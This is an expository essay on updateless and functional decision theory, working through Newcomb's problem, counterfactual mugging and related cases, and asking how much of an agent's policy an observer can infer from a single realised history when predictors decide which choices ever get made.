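# Observing Updateless Policies: What Behaviour Shows About Choices Never Made

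## What is a policy, and what makes a decision theory updateless?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose, given what it believes and wants. The standard answer is that the agent should maximise expected utility. For each option, it assigns a number to how good each possible outcome would be, weights that number by the outcome's probability, and adds up the results. It then takes the option with the highest total. Most rival theories accept this method but disagree about which probabilities to use. Updateless decision theory, developed on the web forum LessWrong from 2009 onwards, is one of the more radical proposals. An updateless agent ranks whole plans by the beliefs it held before it observed anything, then carries out the best plan even when doing so looks disadvantageous. Its actions can depend on situations that never arise, so it is hard to study from outside,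 where an observer sees only what did happen.

The two older theories are easiest to tell apart in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes or box B alone. A predictor has already forecast this choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take box B alone, and left it empty otherwise. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) works through a version in which the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

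Under evidential decision theory (EDT), an agent conditions its beliefs on each act in turn and chooses the act with the highest expected value. Given that the agent takes only box B, the box is full with probability 0.99, so the expected value is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Given that the agent takes both boxes, box B is full with probability 0.01, so the expected value is 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. An EDT agent therefore takes only box B.

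An agent following causal decision theory (CDT) considers what each act would cause. The predictor has already filled box B or left it empty, so nothing the agent does now can change its contents. If p is the probability that box B is full, taking it alone has an expected value of p × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more, whatever p is. A CDT agent therefore takes both. A competent predictor can follow the same reasoning and leave box B empty, so CDT agents usually get only $1,000.

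### From actions to policies

CDT and EDT agents have something in common that matters more here than their quarrel over Newcomb's problem. They first adjust their beliefs to what they have seen and then pick the best action for the situation they now take themselves to be in. Choice of this kind is updateful. Leaving aside how each theory handles the link between act and world, the rule is:

After observing x, choose the action a that maximises Σ_w P(w | x) · U(w, a)

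Here w ranges over the possible worlds, P(w | x) is the probability of w given x, and U(w, a) is the utility if the agent does a in w.

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every situation an agent might face. LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* defines it as a mapping from observations to actions. A driver who might see a red or green light, and can stop or go at either, has four policies: always stop, always go, stop only on red, and stop only on green. With n possible observations and k actions, there are k to the power n policies. A decision point is a situation in which the agent must choose, and a branch is one way events could go.

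The updateless rule applies expected utility to policies and leaves the probabilities as they stood at the outset:

Choose the policy π that maximises Σ_w P(w) · U(w, π)

A world w fixes whatever the agent's policy cannot influence, such as how a coin lands. P(w) is the probability of w before any observation. U(w, π) is the utility of the history that results when an agent with policy π lives in w. That history includes anything others do because they have forecast π. When the agent observes x, it takes the action that the policy with the highest expected utility assigns to x. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives an equivalent procedure and points out that an algorithm that remembers its best mapping needs no further expected-utility calculations.

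An updateless agent still uses evidence, though the name misleads people into thinking otherwise. *Towards a New Decision Theory* (Dai, 2009), the post that founded updateless decision theory, gives an example. An urn holds five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the agent must state the probability that the next ball is red, and it is scored on accuracy. Under the best policy, chosen before any draw, the agent uses the draws it has seen to answer with the number of red balls left divided by the total number left. Ordinary updating would give the same answer.

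This agreement is no accident. Suppose that the policy has no influence on what the agent observes, and that how well things go in a world depends only on what the agent does after the observation it makes there. The prior-weighted sum then splits into one piece for each observation:

Σ_x P(x) · Σ_w P(w | x) · U(w, π(x))

The agent can maximise each branch's part of the sum separately, and an updateful agent does so. Updateful and updateless agents can choose differently when something in one branch depends on what the agent would do in another, because the sum can then no longer be split by branch. Predictors create that dependence, so they appear in nearly all the test cases.

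Dai's first version judged each action by the prior but still chose one action at a time. The LessWrong page gives an example where this can fail. Someone tosses a coin, shows it to the agent and offers a choice of $10 or $20, but pays nothing if a simulation of the agent, shown the other face, picks a different sum. An agent that expects the simulation to pick $10 does best to pick $10 too, so it can get stuck with the smaller sum. Dai fixed this by comparing whole policies. Picking $20 on either face is worth $20, picking $10 on either face is worth $10, and the mixed policies are worth nothing, so the agent picks $20 whichever face it sees.

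### Counterfactual mugging

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes the case where updateless and updateful choice differ most starkly. Omega, a perfectly honest predictor, tosses a fair coin. Omega asks the agent for $100 if the coin lands tails, and gives the agent $10,000 if it lands heads, provided that the agent would have paid on tails. The agent learns these rules only after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the $100.

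Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing is worth $0, because no money changes hands on either side of the coin. After tails, paying is a loss of $100 and refusing costs nothing. An updateless agent goes by the calculation from before the toss and pays. CDT and EDT agents go by the later one and keep their money.

Nesov rules out several other reasons to pay. The agent could not have signed a contract beforehand, because it did not know about the game. It will never meet Omega again, so it has no reputation to build. Nesov also stipulates that the coin is deterministic, so that no one can justify paying for the sake of a parallel quantum world where it fell the other way.

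Paying can be the better policy even if Omega is fallible. If Omega forecasts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability r, paying has an expected value of $5,000r − $50 and refusing has an expected value of $5,000(1 − r). For an agent who values money linearly, paying is therefore better when r exceeds 0.505, which is barely above chance.

Dai writes the problem as a short computer program, with heads and tails swapped. If the coin lands one way, the program calls the agent's decision algorithm and deducts $100 if the answer is to give. If it lands the other way, the program calls Omega's prediction of that answer and adds $10,000 if the prediction is to give. The agent weights the two final balances at one half each. It never sets the probability of the result that didn't occur to zero, even though it has seen the coin.

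Whether an updateless agent pays Omega depends on its prior, as a reader of Nesov's post showed with a reversed version of the problem. "No-mega" gives $10,000 to exactly those agents who would have refused to pay Omega. Suppose the agent will meet No-mega with probability p and Omega otherwise. A payer expects $4,950 × (1 − p) and a refuser expects $10,000 × p, so paying is the better policy only if p is below about 0.33. An updateless agent therefore pays only if its prior makes Omega more than about twice as likely as No-mega.

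### Functional decision theory

Yudkowsky and Soares reach much the same verdicts in different terms. Under their functional decision theory (FDT), an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of the mathematical function it computes, wherever that function is computed. They give the example of two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, both computing 6288 + 1048. Neither affects the other, but anyone who sees 7336 on one can be confident that the other shows it too, and it would be odd to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. Yudkowsky and Soares call this relation subjunctive dependence, and it also holds between an agent and a predictor with an accurate model of that agent.

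Their formula runs:

After observing x, choose the action a that maximises E( V | do( FDT(P, G, x) = a ) )

V is utility, P is the agent's probability distribution, and G is a graph of what depends on what. The "do" operation sets a variable directly and carries the change along the graph's arrows. In the corresponding formula for CDT, the agent sets its physical act and also conditions on having seen x. An FDT agent instead sets the output of its function. Levinstein and Soares (2020) summarize this in *Cheating Death in Damascus* as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The FDT agent does not condition on x, which enters only as an input to the function. When Omega asks it for $100, it therefore evaluates its function returning "pay" on the input "tails" with the coin still at even odds, and again calculates an expected value of $4,950.

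As written, this formula selects one action for one input, so it looks closer to Dai's first version than to the policy rule. In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say that they prefer a formulation in which the agent compares policies, and that the difference matters only in certain problems with several agents. Dai's approach and FDT also differ in how the agent reasons from its choice to the rest of the world. Dai leans towards conditioning, as in EDT, whereas FDT uses CDT's graph surgery. In both, the agent must consider what would follow if a function returned an output that, mathematically, it does not return. Nobody has a satisfactory general account of such reasoning, and Yudkowsky and Soares call the lack of one the main drawback of FDT relative to CDT. People also disagree about when two systems count as computing the same function.

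FDT and EDT recommend different actions in a blackmail case that appears in both papers. A homeowner has heard a rumour of termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and accurate predictor sends her a letter explaining that it was sent if and only if either there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will refuse. An EDT agent pays because, given the letter, paying is proof that the house has no termites. FDT and updateless agents refuse because the owner's policy affects which houses receive letters but not which houses have termites. If t is the prior chance of termites and the predictor makes no mistakes, an owner who would pay expects to lose $1,000,000t + $1,000(1 − t), while one who would refuse expects to lose $1,000,000t.

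### The transparent Newcomb problem

If box B is also transparent, the agent can see before choosing whether the predictor has filled it. The agent might do one thing on seeing a full box and another on seeing an empty one, so the rule for filling the box has to be more exact. Under the usual rule, the predictor puts the million in box B if and only if she predicts that the agent would take only box B on seeing it full. What the agent would do on seeing it empty doesn't affect whether she fills it.

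CDT and EDT agents agree here. When they see that box B is full, they take both boxes, because the two together are worth $1,001,000 and box B alone is worth $1,000,000. The predictor foresees this and almost always leaves box B empty.

Two possible observations and two possible actions make four policies. The table gives each policy's value before the agent looks, assuming the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time.

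| On seeing box B full | On seeing box B empty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Take B alone | Take both | $990,010 |
| Take B alone | Take B alone | $990,000 |
| Take both | Take both | $11,000 |
| Take both | Take B alone | $10,010 |

An agent with the policy in the top row gets the million 99 times in 100, and the other time finds the box empty and takes the $1,000. Updateless agents and FDT agents both follow this policy, so they leave the $1,000 behind when they see that the box is full. The top two policies differ by only $10 in expected payoff, because what the agent does when the box is empty matters only if the predictor has made a mistake.

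Yudkowsky and Soares argue that this is the same problem as Parfit's hitchhiker, where many people have the opposite intuition. A driver finds a traveller dying in the desert and offers a lift only if she predicts that the traveller will pay her $1,000 on reaching the city. Once in the city, the traveller gains nothing further by paying, but travellers who would not pay are left in the desert.

Counterfactual mugging has a different structure, which LessWrong's page on the problem calls "mixed-upside". The hitchhiker who pays survives in the same history in which she pays, and the agent who leaves the thousand behind gets the million. The agent who pays Omega, however, loses $100, and the whole gain falls in a branch that did not occur.

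### Origins and academic relatives

The transparent-box version of Newcomb's problem is older than updateless theories. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, traces it to Allan Gibbard and William Harper. In their case, the chooser learns what the opaque box contains before deciding whether to take the thousand dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares take their version from a 2006 book by Gary Drescher. According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Nesov posted counterfactual mugging on 19 March 2009 and Dai's post followed on 13 August, though it did not yet use the word "updateless". Dai wrote it partly out of impatience, because Yudkowsky had been discussing a "timeless" decision theory without publishing it. FDT came later, in the papers by Yudkowsky, Soares and Levinstein.

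Economists and philosophers had by then spent two decades discussing a related principle called separability, which holds that a choice should not depend on branches that can no longer occur. *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (Machina 1989) defended people who violate it. On Machina's view, a risk that someone ran but that did not come about is gone in the sense that they have consumed it, but it can still be relevant to what they want next. For someone who maximises expected utility, though, Machina's lost branches make no difference, because they add the same amount to every remaining option. Counterfactual mugging is a stronger challenge to separability because Omega's payment on heads depends on what the agent does on tails. The lost branch therefore affects the prior calculation even for an agent with orthodox preferences.

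Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, from 1990, is nearer in spirit. A resolute agent carries out the plan that looked best at the start even when another action now looks better. Nearer still is the "cohesive decision theory" of Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*. Meacham defines a comprehensive strategy CS as a function from every decision problem to one of the acts available in it, and the agent follows the strategy that maximises

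Σ_i ic(w_i : CS) · iu(w_i)

where ic stands for the agent's initial degrees of belief, evaluated on the supposition that she follows CS, and iu for her initial utilities. Apart from the language of algorithms, this is the updateless rule. The agent does whatever she would have bound herself to do, had she been able to. Unlike McClennen's agent she needs no willpower and no earlier plan, since the rule simply picks out an act, as standard decision theory does.

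Meacham also has to settle which beliefs count as "initial", which the formula doesn't specify. An agent's literal first beliefs seem an arbitrary choice, and Meacham prefers the beliefs that the agent ought to have with no evidence. This still leaves puzzles. In a variant on the LessWrong page, Omega replaces the coin toss with whether the 10,000th digit of pi is odd or even. The agent can work out that digit by arithmetic alone, without observing anything, and it is unclear how much arithmetic an updateless agent should pretend not to have done.

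### Should one pay?

People generally agree that an agent who can commit to paying before the toss should do so, but they disagree about an agent who never had the chance. Nesov's own post gives the main objection, which is that the coin has already landed, paying does no good, and the agent will never see the $10,000. Someone can accept the $4,950 figure and still ask why it should govern the choice of an agent who knows the coin did not land on the winning side.

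Critics of FDT make the same point elsewhere. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, objects that FDT sometimes recommends an option that is certain to be worse than another available one. Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, grants that people who take one transparent box end up far richer, but holds that the predictor is rewarding irrationality. He maintains that taking both boxes is rational because it guarantees $1,000 more than taking one.

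The main reply is that agents with such policies do better on average. In support, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that if it would be rational to commit oneself in advance, it should be rational to act as if one had. They add that an EDT agent about to face transparent boxes would pay for a blindfold, which is an odd thing for a rational agent to want. They concede that both arguments depend on the main reply, because an agent would have no reason to want commitments or blindfolds if these did not lead to better results.

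Greene explains why the two camps argue without addressing each other's question by treating Newcomb's problem as an experiment and asking what the experimenter varies. If she varies the act and holds the contents of the boxes fixed, taking both boxes always wins by $1,000. If she varies the agent's decision theory and lets the predictor respond, agents who take one box win by nearly a million dollars. Greene prefers the second experiment, while someone who thinks rationality is a property of acts will prefer the first. The payoffs can't determine which experiment is the right one to run.

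Meacham's answer to the complaint about outdated beliefs has a similar limit. He is right that if "reasonable" just means maximising expected utility by one's current beliefs, anyone who makes the complaint assumes what is in dispute. But an opponent can say the same of anyone who measures success by the average across branches. For Bermúdez (2010), the difficulty with resolute choice is that the perspective from which it looks compelling is not the one from which it could guide action.

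The appeal to averages also seems stronger for the transparent boxes than for Omega's coin. Agents who would leave the thousand behind are nearly always individually richer than agents who would not, but agents who have paid Omega on tails are each $100 poorer than agents who refused on tails. They do better on average only when the heads cases are included. Defenders of paying have looked for a version without this weakness. In the counterfactual prisoner's dilemma, which the LessWrong page credits to Chris Leong and a user called Cousin_it, Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, and gives the agent $10,000 if it would also have paid on the opposite result. Updateless agents finish $9,900 ahead either way, and updateful agents finish with nothing. This is a good argument against ignoring the other branch altogether, but the agent receives the $10,000 in the same branch where it pays,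 so a critic can pay in this game and still refuse in Nesov's original.

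## How much of a policy can one course of events show?

An observer might want to know whether an agent would pay Omega, whether or not it ought to. Observers see only the realised history, which is the single course of events that actually happens. But an agent's policy also includes off-path choices, which are what it would do at decision points that the realised history never reaches. This gap hardly matters in ordinary life. A passenger who sees a driver stop at a red light will see what she does at a green one within a few minutes. The gap is harder to close when a predictor is involved, because whether an agent reaches a decision point can depend on what it would do there.

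### Counting the policies that remain

An agent with n decision points and k possible actions at each has k^n possible policies. If the realised history passes through m of the decision points, observers learn what the agent does at those m. They can rule out every policy that prescribes something else there, but the remaining policies can still differ at the other n − m points. The number left is

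k^(n − m)

With ten yes-or-no decision points, for example, there are 1,024 policies, and a history that visits three of the points leaves 128.

In the transparent Newcomb problem n and k are both 2, so there are four policies. The agent sees either a full box B or an empty one, so m is 1 and two policies remain. Suppose it sees that B is full and takes only B. Its policy may be to take only B whatever it sees, or to take only B when B is full and both boxes when B is empty. Updateless decision theory recommends the second policy, but an observer who has seen the agent decline a visible $1,000 cannot yet tell which of the two it follows.

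The same arithmetic applies to games without a predictor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner’s Dilemma* discusses David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens on different days, so that one must decide whether to help before the other does. The farmer who decides second has four policies: always help, never help, do what the first farmer did, or do the opposite. If the first farmer helps and gets help in return, the neighbour may be imitating the first farmer or may always help. The difference matters to the first farmer, because a neighbour who always helps would have helped even if the first farmer had stayed at home.

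Longer histories make the shortfall worse. An agent might receive one of two signals each day for ten days and answer yes or no each time, based on all the signals so far. There are two possible situations on the first day, four on the second and 1,024 on the tenth, for a total of 2,046 decision points over the ten days. Observers see the agent's answers at only ten of them. An eleventh day would give observers one more answer but add 2,048 decision points.

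These figures apply to agents that always do the same thing in the same situation. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, treat an agent that randomises as one that consults a source of randomness before it acts. This adds decision points, and an observer who cannot see the source will not know which of them the agent has reached. The formula also counts every policy equally, including the perverse one of taking box B alone only when it is empty. An observer who assumes that the agent is sensible can discard that policy, but this part of the conclusion then comes from the assumption rather than from observation.

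### Which choices come to light

The count does not show which part of a policy will be observed. When a predictor is involved, the prediction helps determine which part that is. The table below covers five problems and assumes that the predictor never errs. In the blackmail case, the blackmailer threatens only people she expects to pay. In the deterrence case, the would-be attacker is the predictor, and she attacks only if she expects no retaliation.

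| Problem | What observers can see | What stays hidden | Kind of agent that never shows itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual mugging | After tails, the agent pays or refuses | After heads, whether it would have paid on tails | None, since payers and refusers both act after tails |
| Transparent Newcomb | The agent takes a full box B alone, or makes its choice with B empty | What it would have done had the contents been different | The agent that would take both boxes on seeing B full |
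| Parfit's hitchhiker | Rescued travellers pay | What travellers whom the driver leaves behind would have done in the city | The traveller who would not pay |
| Blackmail by an accurate predictor | Victims pay | What people who receive no threat would have done | The refuser |
| Deterrent threat | Agents under attack fail to retaliate | What agents whom nobody attacks would have done | The retaliator |

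Agents that would take only box B when it is full get full boxes and show their choice, while agents that would take both never meet a full box. The hitchhiker case works the same way, since a traveller who would keep her money never reaches the city. In the blackmail case, the people who give in are the ones who show their choice. A blackmailer who can tell that someone would refuse has no reason to approach him, so that person never gets the chance to refuse.

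A survey of recorded acts would therefore give a distorted picture of the population. Every traveller in the city pays and every victim of blackmail pays, but there may be many people who would refuse in either situation. The same distortion affects people who try to learn from others' results. MacDermott and colleagues point out that someone can get the probabilities that evidential decision theory needs by watching similar agents in the same situation and recording what they saw, did and gained. In the transparent Newcomb problem with an accurate predictor, that person would have almost no records of agents who saw a full box and took both boxes.

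*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier, 1994) uses a version of Hume's story that is close in structure to the hitchhiker's. A farmer's crops ripen a week before his neighbour's. He wants her help and could promise to help her in return, but he is selling up after the harvest and retiring to Florida, so he will gain nothing by keeping his word. She is a good judge of sincerity and he is a poor deceiver, so if he does not mean to return her help, she will notice and stay at home. A passer-by might see the two of them working together on both farms, or each working alone. If the neighbour judges well enough, the passer-by never sees the farmer accept help and then leave for Florida without returning it. Seeing them work alone is harder to interpret than seeing them work together, because the farmer may be untrustworthy, the neighbour may have misjudged him, or he may never have asked for help.

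Threats are harder still to observe. In *Devil's bargains and the real world* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis considers a country that can prevent an attack only by sincerely intending to retaliate, although retaliation would serve no purpose once the attack had come. Lewis holds that it can be right to form this intention and wrong to act on it, which is consistent because forming it and acting on it are different actions. If the intention works, the country never retaliates. Lewis also mentions that a country might deter an attack by feigning the intention, making retaliation automatic, letting its enemies fear an uncontrolled rage, or leaving them guessing. Years of peace are compatible with a sincere intention, with any of these alternatives, and with an enemy who never meant to attack. Lewis adds that the paradox has nothing to do with nuclear deterrence as the United States actually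 practised it, so it is best read as an account of the logical structure and not of the Cold War.

According to MacIntosh (2022), under Gauthier's 1984 theory it was supposedly rational to form and carry out both cooperative assurances and deterrent threats, while under his 1994 theory this was true only of the assurances. The two kinds of commitment look very different to an observer when they succeed. When an assurance succeeds, the neighbour helps and the farmer then openly keeps his word. A threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out, so anyone who sees a person carry one out is seeing deterrence that has failed.

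*Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (Parfit 2001) gives an example of how such a disposition can show in behaviour. Two people share a desert island, and each can read the other's character. One habitually threatens to set off a bomb, hoping to make the other her slave. The other responds by becoming someone who ignores threats, which should make threatening pointless. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. Parfit uses the example to argue, against Gauthier, that ignoring this threat would be irrational even if it was rational to become someone who would ignore it. The lapse also makes the disposition observable. If the bomber had kept in mind what she knew about the other's character, she would have made no threat, and the other would have behaved like someone without the disposition.

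A predictor's selection need not hide one kind of agent completely. In the termite case from the previous section, the predictor writes only to owners of sound houses who would pay and owners of infested houses who would refuse, so observers can see both responses. If one house in ten has termites and half of all owners would pay, nine letters in ten go to payers. Payers and refusers have termites equally often, but observers could easily conclude that refusing goes with termites, because every refuser they see has an infested house and every payer has a sound one.

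Updateless behaviour can sometimes be observed. In counterfactual mugging, an observer can see an updateless agent hand over $100 after tails. The problem has only one decision point, so the formula gives 2^(1 − 1) = 1 remaining policy after tails, and the observer has seen the whole policy. After heads the agent makes no choice, so both policies remain possible.

When the coin lands tails and the agent pays, the heads branch that gives it a reason to pay never happens. A passer-by sees someone give $100 to a stranger and get nothing back, and may put it down to charity, fear or confusion. Omega's response to heads is also an off-path choice, so nobody who sees only the tails branch can check that Omega would have rewarded a payer and turned away a refuser. This is partly why the problem has to stipulate that Omega is honest. After heads, observers may see the agent receive $10,000, but they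 can't see that it would have paid after tails, which is what earned the reward.

### The predictor's act as evidence

If the coin lands heads, Omega pays only agents that it expects would have paid on tails. If Omega's forecasts are good, an observer who sees the payout has strong evidence that the agent would have paid on tails, even without seeing it choose.

Let q be the observer's prior probability that the agent would pay on tails. Let r be the probability that Omega forecasts correctly, and suppose it is the same for payers and refusers. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that the agent would have paid, given a payout, is

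qr / [qr + (1 − q)(1 − r)]

With q at 0.5 and r at 0.99, this is 0.495 / (0.495 + 0.005) = 0.99. The observer can be 99 per cent confident that the agent would have handed over the $100, even though the observer never saw it being asked.

The transparent Newcomb problem works the same way. Let q now be the prior probability that the agent would take a full box B alone. If the box turns out to be empty, the probability becomes

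q(1 − r) / [q(1 − r) + (1 − q)r]

With the same numbers, this is 0.005 / 0.5 = 0.01, so there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent would have left the $1,000 behind and the predictor misjudged it.

A predictor's act multiplies the odds on the hidden choice by r / (1 − r), or by 99 in this example, so the final odds depend on the initial odds. If only one agent in a thousand would pay Omega, a payout raises the probability that its recipient would pay from 0.1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Ten out of every eleven agents who collect the $10,000 are refusers whom Omega has misjudged.

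A predictor can be "right 99 per cent of the time" without being able to tell payers from refusers. If 99 agents in 100 would refuse, she can achieve that record by forecasting refusal every time. She then never pays anyone, so her failure to pay a particular agent is no evidence about that agent. For the calculation to work, she must be accurate about payers and refusers separately.

Surprisingly, when this evidence is added to the count for the transparent boxes, an observer learns almost the whole policy if the box is empty but only half of it if the box is full. The formula leaves two policies in either case. Suppose the observer begins by giving each of the four policies a probability of 25 per cent. If the box is full and the agent takes it alone, the two remaining policies have a probability of 50 per cent each, because the predictor ignored what the agent would do with an empty box.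 If the box is empty and the agent takes both, the predictor's act is evidence about what the agent would do with a full one. The probability that the agent takes both boxes whatever it sees is then 99 per cent.

This result depends on the predictor's rule. If she filled the box only for agents she expected to take just that box, whether they saw it full or empty, a full box would be evidence about both choices. An observer who then watched the agent take only the full box could be 99 per cent confident that it would have taken only that box had it been empty.

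### When the predictor's accuracy is in doubt

The calculations so far assume that the observer knows how accurate the predictor is, but in practice that would be uncertain too. Suppose the observer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time and a 50 per cent chance that she decides by tossing a coin. If this uncertainty is independent of the uncertainty about the agent, the observer can use the average accuracy, which is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745. If the observer starts with even odds about the agent, a payout after heads then gives a 74.5 per cent chance that the agent would have paid, and an empty box leaves a 25.5 per cent chance that it would have taken only that box had it been full. If the chance of coin-tossing is only 10 per cent, a payout gives a 94.1 per cent chance that the agent would have paid.

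Doubt about the predictor's rule limits what an observer can learn more than doubt about the predictor's accuracy does. Suppose an observer sees an agent receive $10,000 and thinks it equally likely that the money came from Omega or from No-mega, who rewards refusers. The observer then learns nothing about the agent, however accurate both predictors are.

When the box is full, the history also gives some indication of whether to trust the predictor, because the observer can compare the forecast with the choice. Suppose the observer begins with even odds on whether the agent would take the full box alone or both boxes, and even odds on whether the predictor is 99 per cent accurate or guesses by tossing a coin. If the agent takes the full box alone, the probability that the predictor is accurate rises from 50 to about 66 per cent. If it takes both, that probability falls to about 2 per cent.

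An empty box does not test the predictor, because both sorts of predictor would leave it empty half the time. The observer's opinion of her therefore doesn't change, and the agent never gets to make the choice that would have confirmed or refuted her forecast. Counterfactual mugging is harder still, because the forecast and the choice never appear in the same history. After tails the agent chooses but Omega does nothing that reveals its forecast, while after heads Omega acts on its forecast but the agent has nothing to choose. Observers therefore have to rely on the predictor's word when they cannot check it, and any confidence they have in her must come from outside the history they observe.

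### Hidden from whom?

A predictor who is right 99 per cent of the time about both sorts of agent must have some way of telling them apart. She acts before the agent does, so she cannot rely on its conduct at that decision point. She may have read its program, studied its face or known it for years, but her method must use evidence that correlates with the hidden choice. The policy is therefore hidden only from someone who observes conduct alone. An observer with access to the predictor's evidence would be in as good a position as she is to infer the policy.

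MacDermott and colleagues reach a related conclusion by asking when such problems make sense. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she predicts that the agent will take it alone, with no mention of what the agent will have seen. An agent might have the policy of taking box B alone exactly when it is empty. If she fills the box, the agent takes both, and if she leaves it empty, the agent takes it alone, so she is wrong either way and nobody can stipulate that she is accurate. This contradiction disappears if she predicts what the agent would do on seeing one particular thing, such as a full box. MacDermott and colleagues conclude more generally that an accurate prediction should depend on the agent's decision rule, which in these problems is the same thing as its policy, and not on the act itself. If they are right, any well-posed version of these problems already includes a predictor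 whose forecasts track part of the agent's policy.

Parfit gives an example in which the evidence is ordinary. A robber threatens to kill a man's children unless the man opens his safe. The man takes a drag that makes him temporarily insane, so that threats no longer move him. Gauthier had objected that the man's crazy behaviour is useful to him, since it convinces the robber. Parfit therefore adds that the robber sees him take the drug and knows what it does, so the man doesn't need to act crazy to convince him. The robber knows how the man would respond to a threat because he knows what caused the disposition. A witness who arrived later and saw only the robber leaving would not know why he left.

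An accurate predictor may know little about the individual, however. She might ask only what the agent studied, having found that economists nearly always take both boxes and theologians nearly always take one. Her forecasts might be right 99 per cent of the time, and the Bayesian calculation would hold for an agent about whom the observer knew nothing else. But because she relies only on a fact about two groups, she would misjudge any theologian who had decided to take both boxes. An observer who had talked briefly to that theologian might do better.

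Gauthier distinguishes agents by how easily others can read them. Other people can see a transparent agent's intentions completely, a translucent agent's partly, and an opaque agent's not at all. (Greene warns that "transparency" in Gauthier's and Parfit's discussions refers to agents that others can predict, not to see-through boxes.) The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy remarks that nobody thinks human beings are fully transparent, but that our success in predicting one another suggests we are at least translucent. Firms and countries may be easier to read than individuals, because they often have to deliberate in public before they act.

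Parfit had objected that it would be better still to seem trustworthy while remaining ready to break one's word. Gauthier replied that people are too translucent to manage this reliably. How translucent they must be for sincerity to be the better policy depends on the stakes. Suppose that the neighbour's help is worth 3 to the farmer, that he loses 1 by returning it, and that she judges his intentions correctly with probability r. A sincere farmer expects to gain 2r and an insincere one 3(1 − r), so the sincere farmer does better if r is greater than 0.6.

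That calculation assumes the neighbour reads faces with a fixed accuracy, but she is presumably making choices too. Franssen (1994), in *Constrained maximization reconsidered*, makes a similar objection to Gauthier's own model. Franssen first improves the model by allowing for accidental exploitation and working out limits on the parameters that measure translucency. Franssen still finds the argument defective, because it arguably covers only a single rational actor who joins a population of simple rule-followers.

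The same parameter r determines how much an outsider can learn from the farmers' conduct. An untrustworthy farmer gets the chance to break his word only if the neighbour misjudges him, which happens with probability 1 − r. If farmers are opaque and she is guessing, half of the untrustworthy ones get her help and then leave for Florida, where the outsider can see that they broke their word. If she is right 99 per cent of the time, only one in a hundred does. So the better she can read untrustworthy farmers, the less often their conduct gives them away. Her own decision becomes more informative as r rises, from revealing nothing about the farmer when she is guessing to revealing almost everything when she is nearly always right.

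Game theorists have since developed a different notion of translucency, which concerns what a player believes. The usual assumption is that if one player switched strategies, the others would carry on as before (Halpern and Pass 2013, *Game Theory with Translucent Players*). A translucent player may instead believe that her switching would lead others to switch too. This matters in the prisoner's dilemma, where each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. Halpern and Pass show that if players are rational and would still think each other rational after a switch, they can rule out a strategy only when its best possible payoff is lower than the worst possible payoff of some alternative. The players then repeat this test on the strategies that remain. Cooperation passes because its best result, mutual cooperation,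 is better than the worst result of defecting, mutual defection.

Capraro and Halpern (2016), in *Translucent Players*, use the idea to explain many of the regularities in how people cooperate in experiments. A player who is tempted to defect may worry that the other player will sense his guilt. Seeing someone cooperate once is therefore weak evidence about her character. She may keep faith with those who keep faith with her, or she may be acting in her own interest and expect others to notice if she planned to defect.

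Reading someone's intention is also different from reading their policy. Gauthier's neighbour judges whether the farmer now sincerely means to help. Gauthier grants that the farmer could give his word sincerely and still fail to keep it, but he could not choose both together, because a sincere assurance requires him to believe that he will honour it. If the farmer changes his mind after his own corn is in, the neighbour will have read his intention correctly and still have been wrong about what he would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia raises the same worry about transparent players in general, that a player may not carry out a visible intention if there is something to gain by ignoring it.

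If an agent is a computer program, anyone with its code has the rule that will produce its choice, but may still be unable to predict that choice. MacDermott and colleagues note that other agents can inspect the source code or model weights of AI systems. The encyclopedia describes the work of the philosopher Peter Danielson, who wrote programs for the prisoner's dilemma that could read and execute one another before they moved. Suppose two such programs each try to predict the other's move and do the opposite. Depending on how they are written, each may keep running the other for ever, so that neither makes a move to predict.

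## Is there a fact about what an agent would do in a situation that cannot arise?

An observer who tries to infer an off-path choice assumes that there is a fact about what the agent would choose. This is easy to accept when the predictor makes mistakes. If she misjudges one agent in a hundred, a few agents who would take both transparent boxes find box B full, and an observer can see what they choose. If the predictor is perfect, an agent who would take both boxes when B is full never finds it full. But the predictor leaves B empty because of what the agent would do if it were full, and it is unclear what it means to say what the agent would do in a situation it could not possibly face.

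*Counterfactuals for Perfect Predictors*, a LessWrong post, describes the problem for Parfit's hitchhiker. Asking whether it is rational never to pay requires imagining a traveller who never pays but still arrives in the city. A perfect predictor would have left her in the desert, so the story contradicts itself. In standard logic every statement follows from a contradiction (the principle of explosion), so one can prove both that the traveller keeps her money and that she pays. Agents who do reach the situation that would reveal their policy have a problem too. According to *Deconfusing Logical Counterfactuals*, an agent that sees a full box and knows the predictor is perfect may find that only one choice is consistent with what it knows, which leaves it nothing to decide.

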